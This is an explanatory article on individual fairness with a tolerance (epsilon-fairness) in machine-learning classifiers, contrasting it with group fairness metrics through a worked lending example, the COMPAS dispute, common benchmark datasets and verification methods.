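# Individual fairness with a tolerance, and how it differs from group fairness metrics

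## Comparing pairs of people and comparing groups

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike in the respects that matter for a decision, such as who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail, get the same outcome. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put this idea into mathematical form and contrasted it with tests that compare whole groups, such as comparing the share of men a bank approves with the share of women. They thought equal shares were insufficient because a bank can equalise them and still treat particular people in a blatantly unfair way.

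One version of individual fairness uses a tolerance, ε. It requires that two people get the same outcome if they differ in sex, race or another protected attribute, and by no more than ε in everything else. This definition compares pairs of people, while the better-known fairness metrics compare groups. The two are easy to mix up because people use the word "fair" for both.

### A lender with one cut-off

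To illustrate the difference between the two comparisons, suppose a lender knows only each applicant's income (in thousands, from 0 to 100) and group (A or B). The lender approves applicants with an income of 50 or more and rejects the rest.

A rule like this, which assigns each input one of a fixed set of outcomes, is a classifier. Most classifiers compute a number, the score, and compare it with a cut-off. Here the score is the income and the cut-off is 50. A trained model would typically use an estimated probability of repayment as the score, but would still compare it with a cut-off. Group membership is the protected attribute, meaning that it is not supposed to affect the outcome, and income is a non-protected attribute. The input domain is the set of all attribute combinations over which a property has to hold. For this lender, it contains every income from 0 to 100 paired with each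 group, even if no one with that combination ever applies.

Are similar people treated alike? Take an applicant from A and an applicant from B who both earn 62. Both get the loan. Since the lender's rule makes no use of group membership, changing A to B never changes a decision, at any income. (A pair with incomes of 49 and 51 is a harder matter, and there the answer depends on the tolerance.)

To tell whether the groups fare equally, we need counts of the people who actually apply. Suppose 100 people apply from each group and we know who would repay, though a real lender never finds this out for the people it refuses.

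| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 27 |
| Would repay, refused | 6 | 3 |
| Would default, approved | 6 | 3 |
| Would default, refused | 34 | 67 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

### Four ways to compare the groups

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of the favourable outcome. The lender fails it by approving 60% of group A and 30% of group B, but it is less clear whether that is a fault. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two objections from Dwork and colleagues. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. And a lender with perfect foresight who approved only the people who would repay, 60 in group A and 30 in group B, would still violate it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair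 prediction with disparate impact*, considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

Hardt and colleagues proposed comparing only people with the same true outcome. Among those who would repay, the lender approves 54 of 60 in group A and 27 of 30 in group B. This share, called the true positive rate, is 0.90 in both groups. Among those who would default, the lender approves 6 of 40 in A and 3 of 70 in B, which gives false positive rates of 0.15 and about 0.04. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups. The lender fails this criterion because a future defaulter from A is more than three times as likely to get a loan as one from B. The lender meets a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only the true positive rates to match.

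Predictive parity instead requires the share of approved applicants who repay to be the same in both groups. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value. In group A, 54 of the 60 people the lender approves repay, and in group B, 27 of 30 do. The share is again 0.90 in both groups, so predictive parity holds.

Calibration applies the same idea to each value of a score instead of to everyone above the cut-off. If a model gives people a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% of them should repay within each group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that without calibration, equal scores stand for different risks in the two groups, which gives whoever uses the scores a reason to take group membership into account. Papers sometimes confuse calibration with predictive parity. For example, Wu, Blume and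 Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, define calibration correctly in words but give the formula for predictive parity. A calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off, as Chouldechova points out, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in the two groups.

Demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity use nothing about a person beyond their group, the decision and the true outcome. Calibration uses the score in place of the decision. None of these metrics uses individual features such as income. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) draws this contrast between statistical and similarity-based notions of fairness. The table above does not include incomes, so it cannot show whether two applicants with similar incomes got the same decision.

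Group criteria often have their own tolerance, distinct from ε. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness*, regard exact equality as unlikely in practice. In their example, a model that predicts income from census data passes if its rates of high-income predictions for men and women differ by no more than ten percentage points. This tolerance limits the difference between two groups' rates, while the tolerance in ε-fairness limits how far apart two people may be in an attribute, such as income, and still count as similar.

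### Why the criteria cannot all hold

The lender applies the same cut-off to everyone and still fails two of the criteria. Given the counts, a cleverer rule is unlikely to pass them all.

Hold the true positive rate and the positive predictive value at 0.90 in both groups. Approved repayers are then nine tenths of all repayers, and for every nine of them there is one approved defaulter. So the number of approved defaulters is a tenth of the number of repayers: 6 in group A, 3 in group B. To get the false positive rate, divide by the number of defaulters, which is 40 in A and 70 in B. Group A has both the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. Chouldechova gives the general relation, which in the lender's terms reads

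FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

where p is the share of the group that would repay (the base rate), FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. For group A this is 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 0.15. For group B the first factor falls to 3/7 and the result to 0.043. When base rates differ, equal values of PPV and TPR force the false positive rates apart.

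Fixing one criterion worsens another. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.15, the lender would have to approve 10 or 11 of its defaulters instead of 3, and then only about 72% of the approved applicants from B would repay. Demographic parity at 60% would lower that share further, because only 30 people in group B would repay, so at least half of its 60 loans would go bad.

This arithmetic was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating, and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected, because any tool with predictive parity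 must have unequal error rates when base rates differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

One way round the formula is for the lender to approve the same 54 and 27 repayers and no defaulters. The positive predictive value would then be 1 and the false positive rate 0 in both groups. Predictive parity and equalised odds would both hold, although the lender would still refuse nine people who would have repaid. But calibration would fail if we treat the decision as a score with two values, because 6 of the 46 people refused in A would have repaid (13%), against 3 of the 73 refused in B (4%). The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues covers this case too. It shows that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: calibration within each group, the same average score among the repayers of both groups,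 and the same average score among the defaulters. Even a score that nearly meets all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an equation for how much unfairness has to remain. To apply it to the lender, each decision is treated as a prediction of repayment, equal to the repayment rate of everyone who received that decision, with both groups pooled. The prediction is 0.90 for the approved and 0.08 for the refused, and the mean squared error is 0.082. Group A has 60 of the 90 repayers and 40 of the 110 defaulters, and the difference between those two shares is 0.303. Multiplying this difference by the error gives about 0.025, which the paper calls the total unfairness budget. The budget equals a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups. About 0.014 of it comes from the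 refused applicants, of whom 15% in A and 4% in B would have repaid, and 0.011 comes from the unequal false positive rates.

For given base rates, only better prediction reduces the total. When Elzayn and Goldin ran standard fairness corrections on the COMPAS data, the methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to widen another, and the total grew as well. The total is a sum of signed gaps, so gaps in opposite directions cancel, and individual gaps can be large even when the total is small. The equation includes neither demographic parity nor any comparison of individual applicants, and the conflict described here is among group criteria.

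### Four recurring data sets

Much of the experimental evidence on both kinds of fairness comes from the same few datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS, 35 of German Credit and 19 of Bank Marketing. *FairRF* (2026), a study of methods for making software fairer, still uses all four.

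The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The prediction has little practical use. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Because so few Black people and women in the data earn more than $50,000, a simple model is more accurate for them than for everyone else, which is unusual. Ding and colleagues also found that moving the threshold substantially changed both the size of the fairness violations and the effectiveness of the methods meant to remove them.

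German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether the borrower kept to the contract. It includes only people who got a loan, and bad loans are heavily oversampled. More seriously, single men share a code with women who are not single, so a borrower's sex cannot be recovered, according to the notes to a corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019). Many studies have still used sex as the protected attribute. This invalidates a test on pairs, because an experimenter who "changes the sex" of a record cannot know what has changed.

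The Bank Marketing dataset comes from the telephone campaigns of a Portuguese bank between 2008 and 2010. The task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. The protected attribute is usually age, and *FairRF* divides young from old at 25. One input, the length of the call, strongly predicts the outcome but is known only after the call ends. According to the variable notes in R Documentation's *bank {nlpred}*, a realistic model should leave it out.

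The COMPAS data are records that ProPublica compiled on defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years. As Fabris and colleagues stress, the records actually contain re-arrests, so differences in policing affect the labels. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a processing error. ProPublica had dropped defendants it could not observe for two years, but only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. When Barenstein removes them, the positive predictive value changes noticeably, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. ProPublica's finding about error rates still holds after this correction, but the base rates of 51% and 39% are probably too high.

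Results from these four tables may not carry over to others. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran seven methods for reducing group unfairness on 136 combinations of data set and protected attribute. The ranking of the methods varied considerably between combinations, and none consistently performed best.

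## The definition, part by part

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, introduced ε-fairness as a property to check in trained neural networks. They define it by the kind of pair it rules out. Let x and x′ be two inputs, x_i the value of attribute i in x, and M(x) the outcome that the model M gives x. The model is ε-fair if the input domain contains no pair x, x′ that meets all three of these conditions:

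1. |x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every non-protected attribute i
2. x_j ≠ x′_j for at least one protected attribute j
3. M(x) ≠ M(x′)

A pair that meets all three conditions is a violating pair, and the model fails if the domain contains even one.

Each non-protected attribute has its own tolerance ε_i, in its own units. Biswas and Rajan give five years of age as an example. Each tolerance applies separately, so two people can differ by the full tolerance in age, income and hours worked all at once and still count as similar. Attributes like occupation have no natural measure of difference. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, set the distance between any two different categories to 1 and the tolerance to 0.5, so the categories must match.

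The tolerance does not apply to protected attributes. Two people can differ in them by any amount, since it makes no sense to call one race close to another. If there are several protected attributes, a difference in one is enough. The last condition compares outcomes, not scores, so it treats a narrow refusal and a clear refusal the same.

With ε = 5, the lender who approves incomes of 50 or more and ignores group membership is not ε-fair. For example, an applicant from A with an income of 48 and an applicant from B with an income of 52 are a violating pair, because their incomes are only 4 apart, they belong to different groups and they get different decisions. All of the lender's violating pairs lie around the cut-off, with one income between 45 and 50 and the other between 50 and 55. Applicants with incomes of 44 and 50 also get different decisions, but they are 6 apart and do not count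 as similar. At ε = 0, the two incomes have to be equal, so there are no violating pairs and the lender passes.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives an example with two non-protected attributes, income (from 0 to 1000) and age, each with a tolerance of 5. Race is the protected attribute, with codes from 0 to 4. The model adds up the outputs of three decision trees and approves the loan if the sum is positive. For a 52-year-old with race code 0 and an income of 302, the sum is 0.85 + 0.70 − 1.30 = 0.25, an approval. For a 52-year-old with race code 1 and an income of 298, it is −0.17 + 0.70 − 1.30 = −0.77, a refusal. This is a violating pair, although none of the trees distinguishes code 0 from code 1. The decision changed because one income is above 300 and the other below. If only the first applicant's race code changes, from 0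 to 2, the sum is −0.62, also a refusal, and race alone made the difference. The definition counts both pairs as violations without distinguishing between them.

### From a similarity metric to a tolerance

The definition goes back to Dwork and colleagues, whose version has neither a tolerance nor a list of protected attributes. They start from a similarity metric d, which gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of one particular task. For a loan it might express how close two people are in creditworthiness. The model M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and the requirement is that for every two people x and y

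D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. This is the Lipschitz condition, named after a term in mathematics for functions whose output can change only so fast as the input changes. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Two people at distance 0.1 can then differ by at most ten percentage points. Dwork and colleagues also consider a stricter D based on ratios, under which chances of 1% and 3% are far apart because one is three times the other.

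A hard cut-off at an income of 50 satisfies this condition only if the metric puts applicants on 50 and 49.99 at the greatest possible distance, because the lender approves the first with probability 1 and the second with probability 0. Suppose a regulator sets the distance to the difference in income divided by 20, regardless of group. The lender could comply by drawing lots, with a chance of approval that rises steadily from 0 at an income of 40 to 1 at an income of 60. Applicants on 48 and 52 would then have chances of 40% and 60%, a difference of 0.2, which equals their distance. Many other rules would also comply. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice to the decision-maker, who can look for the rule with the smallest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

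Protected attributes enter the definition only through the metric. The model has to treat two people who differ only in sex identically if the metric puts them at distance 0, but may treat them differently if the metric puts them far apart. So it matters a great deal who chooses the metric. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and open to revision, and expect it to come from a regulator or a civil rights organisation.

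Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that, within a broad family of weighted distances, the tightest metric under which a linear regression model is fair weights each attribute by the absolute value of its coefficient. Suppose a score rises by 0.02 for every thousand of income and by 0.05 for membership in group A. The tightest metric then treats a difference in group like a difference of 2.5 thousand in income. Anyone who thinks group membership should not count can object to that metric.

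*Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) replaces the sliding limit with two thresholds: if two inputs are within ε of each other, their outputs must be within δ. It also replaces the single distance with a separate threshold for each attribute or set of attributes because, they argue, a standard distance ignores the structure of data about people. In their version, a model f is biased if two valid inputs x and x′ differ by no more than the threshold on every attribute, but |f(x) − f(x′)| > δ. For a classifier, δ is 0, so any change of outcome counts.

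A threshold can also be zero, so that the attribute must match, or infinite, so that it can differ freely. With an infinite threshold for the protected attributes and zero for all the others, the definition becomes the attribute-swap test. That test arose separately in software testing, where a 2017 tool called Themis used random inputs to look for discrimination. Biswas and Rajan combined the two lines of work by requiring a pair to differ in a protected attribute, as the testers did, and allowing small differences in everything else, as John and colleagues did.

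### Why a larger tolerance is stricter

Raising the tolerance only adds pairs to the comparison. Any two people within 3 of each other are also within 5, so a model with no violating pair at ε = 5 has none at ε = 3 or ε = 0 either. A model that is ε-fair at any tolerance therefore passes the attribute-swap test, which is the ε = 0 case. But a model can pass the swap test and still fail at a larger tolerance, as the lender does at ε = 5.

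A tolerance makes the fairness requirement stricter, although Biswas and Rajan call the version with a tolerance a relaxed query. They relax the condition on each pair of people, whose non-protected attributes no longer have to be equal. This lets in more pairs, which makes it harder for the model to have no violating pair. They state this clearly, but a reader who sees only the word "relaxed" could easily think that a model that passed the relaxed query had met a lower standard. Some of their queries set an infinite tolerance for one attribute, for example by treating people of different races as similar whatever their marital status.

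The tolerance can have a large effect. For two small networks trained on the Adult data, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) certified 89% and 87% of inputs as fair at zero tolerance, but only 22% and 27% at a tolerance of 0.10.

A larger tolerance makes ε-fairness harder to meet, whereas larger distances in a similarity metric make the Lipschitz condition easier to meet, because they permit larger differences in treatment. Yeom and Fredrikson point out that a model that is fair under one metric is therefore also fair under any metric with larger distances.

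### Definitions that look alike

Researchers use the name "individual fairness" for several different requirements, so the formulas are a better guide than the names. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses it for the attribute-swap test with one protected attribute. Tumlin and colleagues call the swap test "counterfactual fairness", which elsewhere refers to a causal criterion, and keep "individual fairness" for the version with a tolerance.

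| | Pairs covered | Required treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dwork and colleagues | All pairs | Outcome probabilities no further apart than the two people |
| John and colleagues | Every attribute within its threshold | Same outcome, or scores within δ |
| Biswas and Rajan | Non-protected attributes within ε, at least one protected attribute different | Same outcome |
| Athavale and colleagues | Non-protected attributes within ε, all protected attributes different | Same outcome, if the model's confidence in either case is above a threshold κ |
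| Kim and colleagues | Non-protected attributes equal, one chosen protected attribute different | Same outcome |

Biswas and Rajan require the two people to differ in a protected attribute, while John and colleagues do not. For classifiers, the two definitions are still equivalent if the input domain contains every combination of attributes and John and colleagues' version lets protected attributes vary freely. Suppose the model refuses an applicant from A on 48 and approves another from A on 52. Biswas and Rajan's definition does not cover this pair, but it does cover pairs that include a third applicant, from B on 48. If the model refuses the third applicant, that applicant and the one from A on 52 violate the definition. If it approves the third applicant, that applicant and the one from A on 48 violate it. Any violation within a group therefore implies one across groups. With an output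 slack, the definitions match less closely. If the scores of similar applicants from different groups never differ by more than δ, the scores of similar applicants from the same group could still differ by up to 2δ.

Athavale and colleagues' formula requires all protected attributes to differ, which can change the result. Suppose sex and group are both protected, each with two values, and a lender approves men from A and women from B and refuses everyone else. The lender passes under this formula because changing sex and group together never changes the decision, but it fails under Biswas and Rajan's definition because changing sex alone always does. This loophole closes if there are three groups, because a man from A can become a woman from B, a man from C and then a woman from A, with both attributes changing at every step. The loophole doesn't affect Athavale and colleagues' own experiments,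 which protect one attribute at a time.

Some pairs are impossible if everything else stays fixed. A married man in the Adult data has the relationship "husband", so *Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes this to "wife" when it changes his sex.

Definitions also differ in how many people they cover. Local fairness concerns one given person, while global fairness concerns every possible person. Kim and colleagues describe a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and years of experience from 0 to 5. A woman and a man with the top score and five years of experience both get a positive decision, so the network is fair for these two. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, the woman gets a positive decision and the man a negative one, so the network is not locally fair there. To be globally fair, it would have to be fair at all 30 combinations of score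 and experience. Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *Correct-By-Construction* that global fairness implies local fairness, but not the reverse.

Biswas and Rajan define an intermediate case, targeted fairness, which requires fairness only for the inputs the developer cares about, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. A model that meets this definition can still be unfair for other inputs.

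Requiring the same outcome doesn't guarantee nearly the same score, or vice versa. Suppose a model approves anyone with an estimated chance of repayment of at least 0.50, and the output slack is 0.05. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 differ by less than the slack but lead to different outcomes, while 0.60 and 0.95 lead to the same outcome but differ by far more than the slack. The lender is an example of the first case. Its score is the income, so two incomes within 5 of each other give scores within 5 of each other. It therefore passes at ε = 5 with an output slack of 5, but fails if the outcomes have to match.

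The meanings of the symbols vary between papers. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses ε for the limit on the difference between outputs and sets it to 0.05. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) uses δ for the limit on how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar, whereas ε-fairness uses ε for that limit.

A fixed tolerance also differs from a limit that grows with distance. ε-fairness applies the same limit to every pair within the tolerance, whether they are 0.01 apart or 4.99, and no limit to pairs beyond it. The Lipschitz condition covers every pair and is tightest for the closest ones. A model that meets it keeps outputs close whenever inputs are close, at every scale, so it also meets a threshold on inputs paired with a suitable threshold on outputs. The reverse does not hold, although *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026),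 a review, describes the two as equivalent. A model that meets one pair of thresholds can still have a sudden jump. If its score rises by 0.05 at an income of exactly 50 and is flat everywhere else, it passes with an output slack of 0.05, yet the scores of two applicants a penny apart can differ by the full 0.05.

### The relation to adversarial robustness

Many of the methods for checking ε-fairness come from research on adversarial robustness, which has a similar formula. A classifier is robust at an input x if every x′ within a small distance of x gets the same outcome as x. The standard example of a failure is a photograph that a network labels differently after a change too small for a person to notice.

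Robustness has no protected attributes. It allows only small changes to any attribute, whereas a fairness test has to allow a complete change of sex or race. Robustness is also usually local, meaning that researchers check it around particular inputs, such as the photographs in a test set. Biswas and Rajan's definition covers every input in the domain.

Kim and colleagues explain that a tool built for local robustness can't be used as is to check global fairness, because it needs a specific person to start from and a global check doesn't provide one. Widening the neighbourhood to include everybody doesn't help, because the tool would then try to prove that all applicants get the same decision, which isn't true of any useful model.

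Robustness also has a global version, which requires that small changes not change the outcome at any input. This version is much closer to ε-fairness. If the input domain contains every combination of attributes, ε-fairness is equivalent to passing the attribute-swap test and being globally robust to changes of up to ε in the non-protected attributes. The two conditions are sufficient because any two people who are similar under the definition can be connected in two steps. Changing the first person's protected attributes to match the second's doesn't affect the outcome, because the model passes the swap test. Changing the remaining attributes to match doesn't affect it either, because the model is robust. Both conditions are also necessary. A pair that fails the swap test violates ε-fairness, and a failure of robustness within one group produces a violating pair across groups, as with the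 applicants on 48 and 52.

The lender passes the swap test but fails global robustness, so its violations at ε = 5 come from the cut-off, not from group membership. Zhao and colleagues treat global robustness as a form of fairness in its own right. That fits Dwork and colleagues' original idea of treating similar people similarly, but it goes beyond the ordinary meaning of discrimination, since the two people treated differently may belong to the same group.

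Kim and colleagues call robustness and individual fairness fundamentally different, while *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classes the Lipschitz condition as an instance of global robustness. Both are right, because Kim and colleagues mean local robustness.

### Two runs and no labels

Showing that a model violates ε-fairness requires comparing its decisions on two similar individuals. If a bank's records show that it refused an applicant from A with an income of 48, that refusal alone doesn't show a violation. Someone must also run the model on a similar applicant from B. Athavale and colleagues classify fairness as a hyperproperty, a computer science term for a property that relates several runs of a program. By contrast, a single run can show that a model violates a requirement to always be at least 90% confident.

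Most verification tools handle only properties of a single run. The usual workaround, self-composition, combines two copies of the network into one larger network with twice as many inputs. One copy receives x and the other x′. The tool then looks for an input to the combined network that meets the three conditions at the top of this section. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also describes the check as a search for two similar people whose outputs differ.

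The three conditions don't depend on the true outcome or on how common a person's attributes are. Checking ε-fairness, unlike checking the group criteria, therefore requires only the model, the tolerances, the list of protected attributes and the input domain. Biswas and Rajan use no labels or training data for the check, although they take the range of each attribute from the data, such as 1 to 100 hours of work a week in the Adult dataset.

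An auditor can check ε-fairness using the model alone, without access to the bank's customers. But the definition doesn't require correct predictions, so a model can be ε-fair and wrong about nearly everyone. A violating pair also counts in full, however unlikely the two people are. In a network trained on Adult, for example, Fairify found a violating pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

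## Why a strict tolerance leaves only constant decisions

The lender who approves incomes of 50 or more fails at ε = 5 because of applicants close to the cut-off. Moving the cut-off to 40 or 70 would only change which pairs of applicants violate the condition. The only rules that pass ignore income and give all applicants the same decision.

### Twelve steps from 20 to 80

Suppose a classifier is ε-fair at ε = 5 for all incomes from 0 to 100 in both groups, and that it refuses an applicant from A with an income of 20. An applicant from B on 25 belongs to the other group and is only 5 away, so the classifier must refuse that applicant too. An applicant from A on 30 is 5 away from the one from B on 25, and again in the other group, so the classifier must also refuse the applicant on 30. The argument continues in the same way:

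A 20 → B 25 → A 30 → B 35 → A 40 → B 45 → A 50 → B 55 → A 60 → B 65 → A 70 → B 75 → A 80

After twelve steps, the classifier has to refuse an applicant from A on 80 because it refused one on 20.

The chain ends in A because the group changes at every step and twelve is an even number. Thirteen steps of about 4.6 each connect the applicant from A on 20 to one from B on 80. Any two applicants can be connected this way by dividing the difference between their incomes into steps no longer than ε, with an even number of steps if they belong to the same group and an odd number if they don't. The outcome has to stay the same at every step, so both applicants get the same outcome.

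The argument fails only if the tolerance is exactly zero, because a smaller positive tolerance just makes the chain longer. At ε = 0.01 (ten dollars if incomes are in thousands of dollars), getting from 20 to 80 takes 6,000 steps, and the conclusion is the same.

If the model uses other attributes, the same argument applies with all of them held fixed, so income makes no difference to anyone's outcome. The argument can be repeated for age, hours worked and any other numeric attribute with a positive tolerance. Attributes that have to match exactly, such as occupation, can still matter, so an ε-fair model could approve every teacher and refuse every plumber.

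Several verification papers mention this problem. Athavale and colleagues note that without some exception near the decision boundary, only "degenerate" networks that give every input the same label can pass. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) argue more briefly, in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, that any classifier with more than one outcome has a boundary, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be as close together as you like. Zhao and colleagues point out that setting a positive tolerance means implicitly assuming that the boundary doesn't depend on continuous attributes.

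### Why "similar" does not carry over

The chain resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient Greek puzzle about heaps of sand. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then removing grains one at a time must eventually leave a heap of a single grain. Both arguments go from one end of a scale to the other in steps that each seem harmless.

Similarity isn't transitive, but getting the same decision is. An income of 20 is similar to 25, and 25 is similar to 30, but 20 isn't similar to 30. If the applicants with incomes of 20 and 25 get the same decision, and so do those with 25 and 30, then all three get the same decision. Requiring the same decision for similar people therefore requires it for everyone connected by a chain of similar people, however different they are.

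The sorites is a paradox because its premises seem true and its conclusion is plainly false. ε-fairness is a requirement, and it involves no contradiction because a bank could meet it by lending to everyone or to no one. Each comparison sounds reasonable on its own, since an extra 4,000 a year seems too little to decide who gets a loan. But a bank that accepts all of these comparisons can't choose its borrowers by income.

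The proof has four premises:

1. Outcomes are hard, meaning that similar people must get exactly the same one.
2. Steps no longer than ε connect all values of the attribute.
3. Every combination of attributes counts, whether or not such a person exists.
4. There are no exceptions, so a single violating pair is enough to fail.

A lender who wants to use income has to give up at least one of them.

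### Allowing small differences in score

One alternative to comparing hard outcomes is to compare scores and let them differ by up to δ. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, checks networks against an (ε, δ) form of global robustness.

Slack adds up along the chain. If the score can change by 0.02 at each step, it can change by 0.24 over the twelve steps from 20 to 80, and by 0.26 over the thirteen steps that end in the other group. A score of 0.30 plus 0.004 for every thousand of income rises by the full 0.02 at each step, reaching 0.70 at an income of 100. A score that runs from 0 to 1 over the same income range would need a slack of at least 0.05.

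But once the lender applies a cut-off to the score, similar applicants on either side of it again get different decisions.

### Drawing lots

Randomised decisions avoid the cut-off. In the lottery that satisfied the Lipschitz condition, the chance of approval rises from 0 at an income of 40 to 1 at an income of 60, so a step of 5 can change it by 0.25. Four steps can therefore take an applicant from certain refusal to certain approval.

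The drawback is that some decisions depend on luck. If the lender draws separately for each applicant, two people who both earn 50 get different decisions half the time. It works better to pick one random cut-off between 40 and 60 and apply it to all applicants. Each applicant's chance of approval stays the same, but people with equal incomes now always get the same decision. Applicants on 48 and 52 get different decisions only if the cut-off falls between them, which has a probability of 0.2, compared with 0.52 for separate draws.

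Applying a cut-off to the probability brings the violations back. If the lender approves everyone whose probability is at least 50%, the result is the original rule with its jump at an income of 50. Dwork and colleagues showed that a rule satisfying the Lipschitz condition still satisfies it after any further processing of the randomly drawn outcome. In their example, an advertising network assigns people to market segments at random, and a credit card company then decides which card to show each segment. Their result doesn't cover a cut-off on the probability, because the cut-off is applied before any draw.

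### Breaking the chain

A lender can also keep hard outcomes and remove some of the links, most simply by setting the tolerance for income to zero. The lender may then use any cut-off, but incomes of 49.99 and 50 no longer count as similar, which defeats the purpose of a tolerance for the attribute that matters most. A mixed setting has a similar drawback. In some of their experiments, Zhao and colleagues set the tolerance to zero for categories and to a tenth of the range for numeric attributes. Ten steps then cross the whole range of any continuous attribute, so a model without violations could base its decisions only on categories.

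Rounding inputs breaks the chain only if the tolerance is smaller than one rounding step. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) converts inputs into discrete values and uses a whole number as the tolerance. Suppose a lender records incomes in bands of ten thousand. With a tolerance of one band, the chain still links each band to the next. With a tolerance of zero, the lender can treat each band differently, but two people whose incomes differ by a penny may fall into different bands. Employers who group test scores into fixed bands have the same problem.

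Another option is to apply the condition only to real applicants, as Dwork and colleagues do in their basic setup, and not to the far larger set of possible descriptions. A chain then needs a real person at every step. Suppose the only applicants are two from A, with incomes of 44 and 53, and two from B, with incomes of 47 and 56. A cut-off at 50 produces no violating pair, because no one below it is within 5 of anyone above it. If someone from B then applies with an income of 49, the lender refuses them, and they form a violating pair with the applicant from A whose income is 53.

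So whether the lender is fair depends on who applies. If thousands of people apply and income is the only non-protected attribute, gaps of more than 5 between neighboring incomes will be rare, and the lender must again make the same decision for almost all of them. With twenty attributes, few applicants will have anyone within the tolerance on all of them, and the requirement may rule out very little. Dwork and colleagues also mention that if only a sample of people is available, extending the rule to everyone else is a further problem.

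### Counting the violations

Giving up the fourth premise means accepting some violations and reporting how common they are. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the cut-off is 50. At ε = 5, the 10% of applicants with incomes between 45 and 55 could each form a violating pair with someone in the other group. At ε = 1, the share is 2%. It is proportional to the tolerance, so it is positive for every tolerance above zero. Kim et al. and Zhao et al. have built tools that compute such shares for trained models.

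The share of applicants with a violating partner depends on how many people are close to the cut-off. If half of all applicants earned between 45 and 55, the share would be 50% under the same rule. It also tends to grow with the number of attributes, because two applicants can differ by the full tolerance on every attribute at once. Suppose the lender adds together income and savings, both spread evenly and independently from 0 to 100, and approves totals of 100 or more. With a tolerance of 5 on each, 19% of applicants have a violating partner. With ten such attributes and a cut-off in the middle, the share is about 40%. This may partly explain why Tumlin and colleagues could certify so few inputs at a tolerance of 0.10.

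A violation share doesn't show what caused the violations. Compare the lender with a biased one that adds 3 to the income of every applicant from A before applying the cut-off of 50:

| Share of applicants with a violating partner | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that ignores group | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Lender that adds 3 for group A | 3% | 4% | 10% |

At ε = 5 the two shares are equal. The pairs that come from the cut-off alone hide the effect of the bonus, which is smaller than the tolerance. A developer who reports only the share at ε = 5 can't tell which lender is discriminating.

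### Excusing low confidence

Athavale and colleagues keep hard outcomes and a positive tolerance, but make an exception for uncertain cases. The last step of a typical classification network, called softmax, turns its raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The outcome is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. Their definition adds a confidence threshold, κ. For every two inputs x and x′ that count as similar, it requires that

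if conf(x) > κ, then M(x) = M(x′)

Only one of the two inputs has to be above the threshold, so a confident decision must agree with the decisions on all similar inputs, including uncertain ones. The paper gives two reasons for the exception. Outcomes have to change somewhere, and they should change where the network is unsure. Inputs that the network classifies with high confidence should be safe from both small changes and discrimination.

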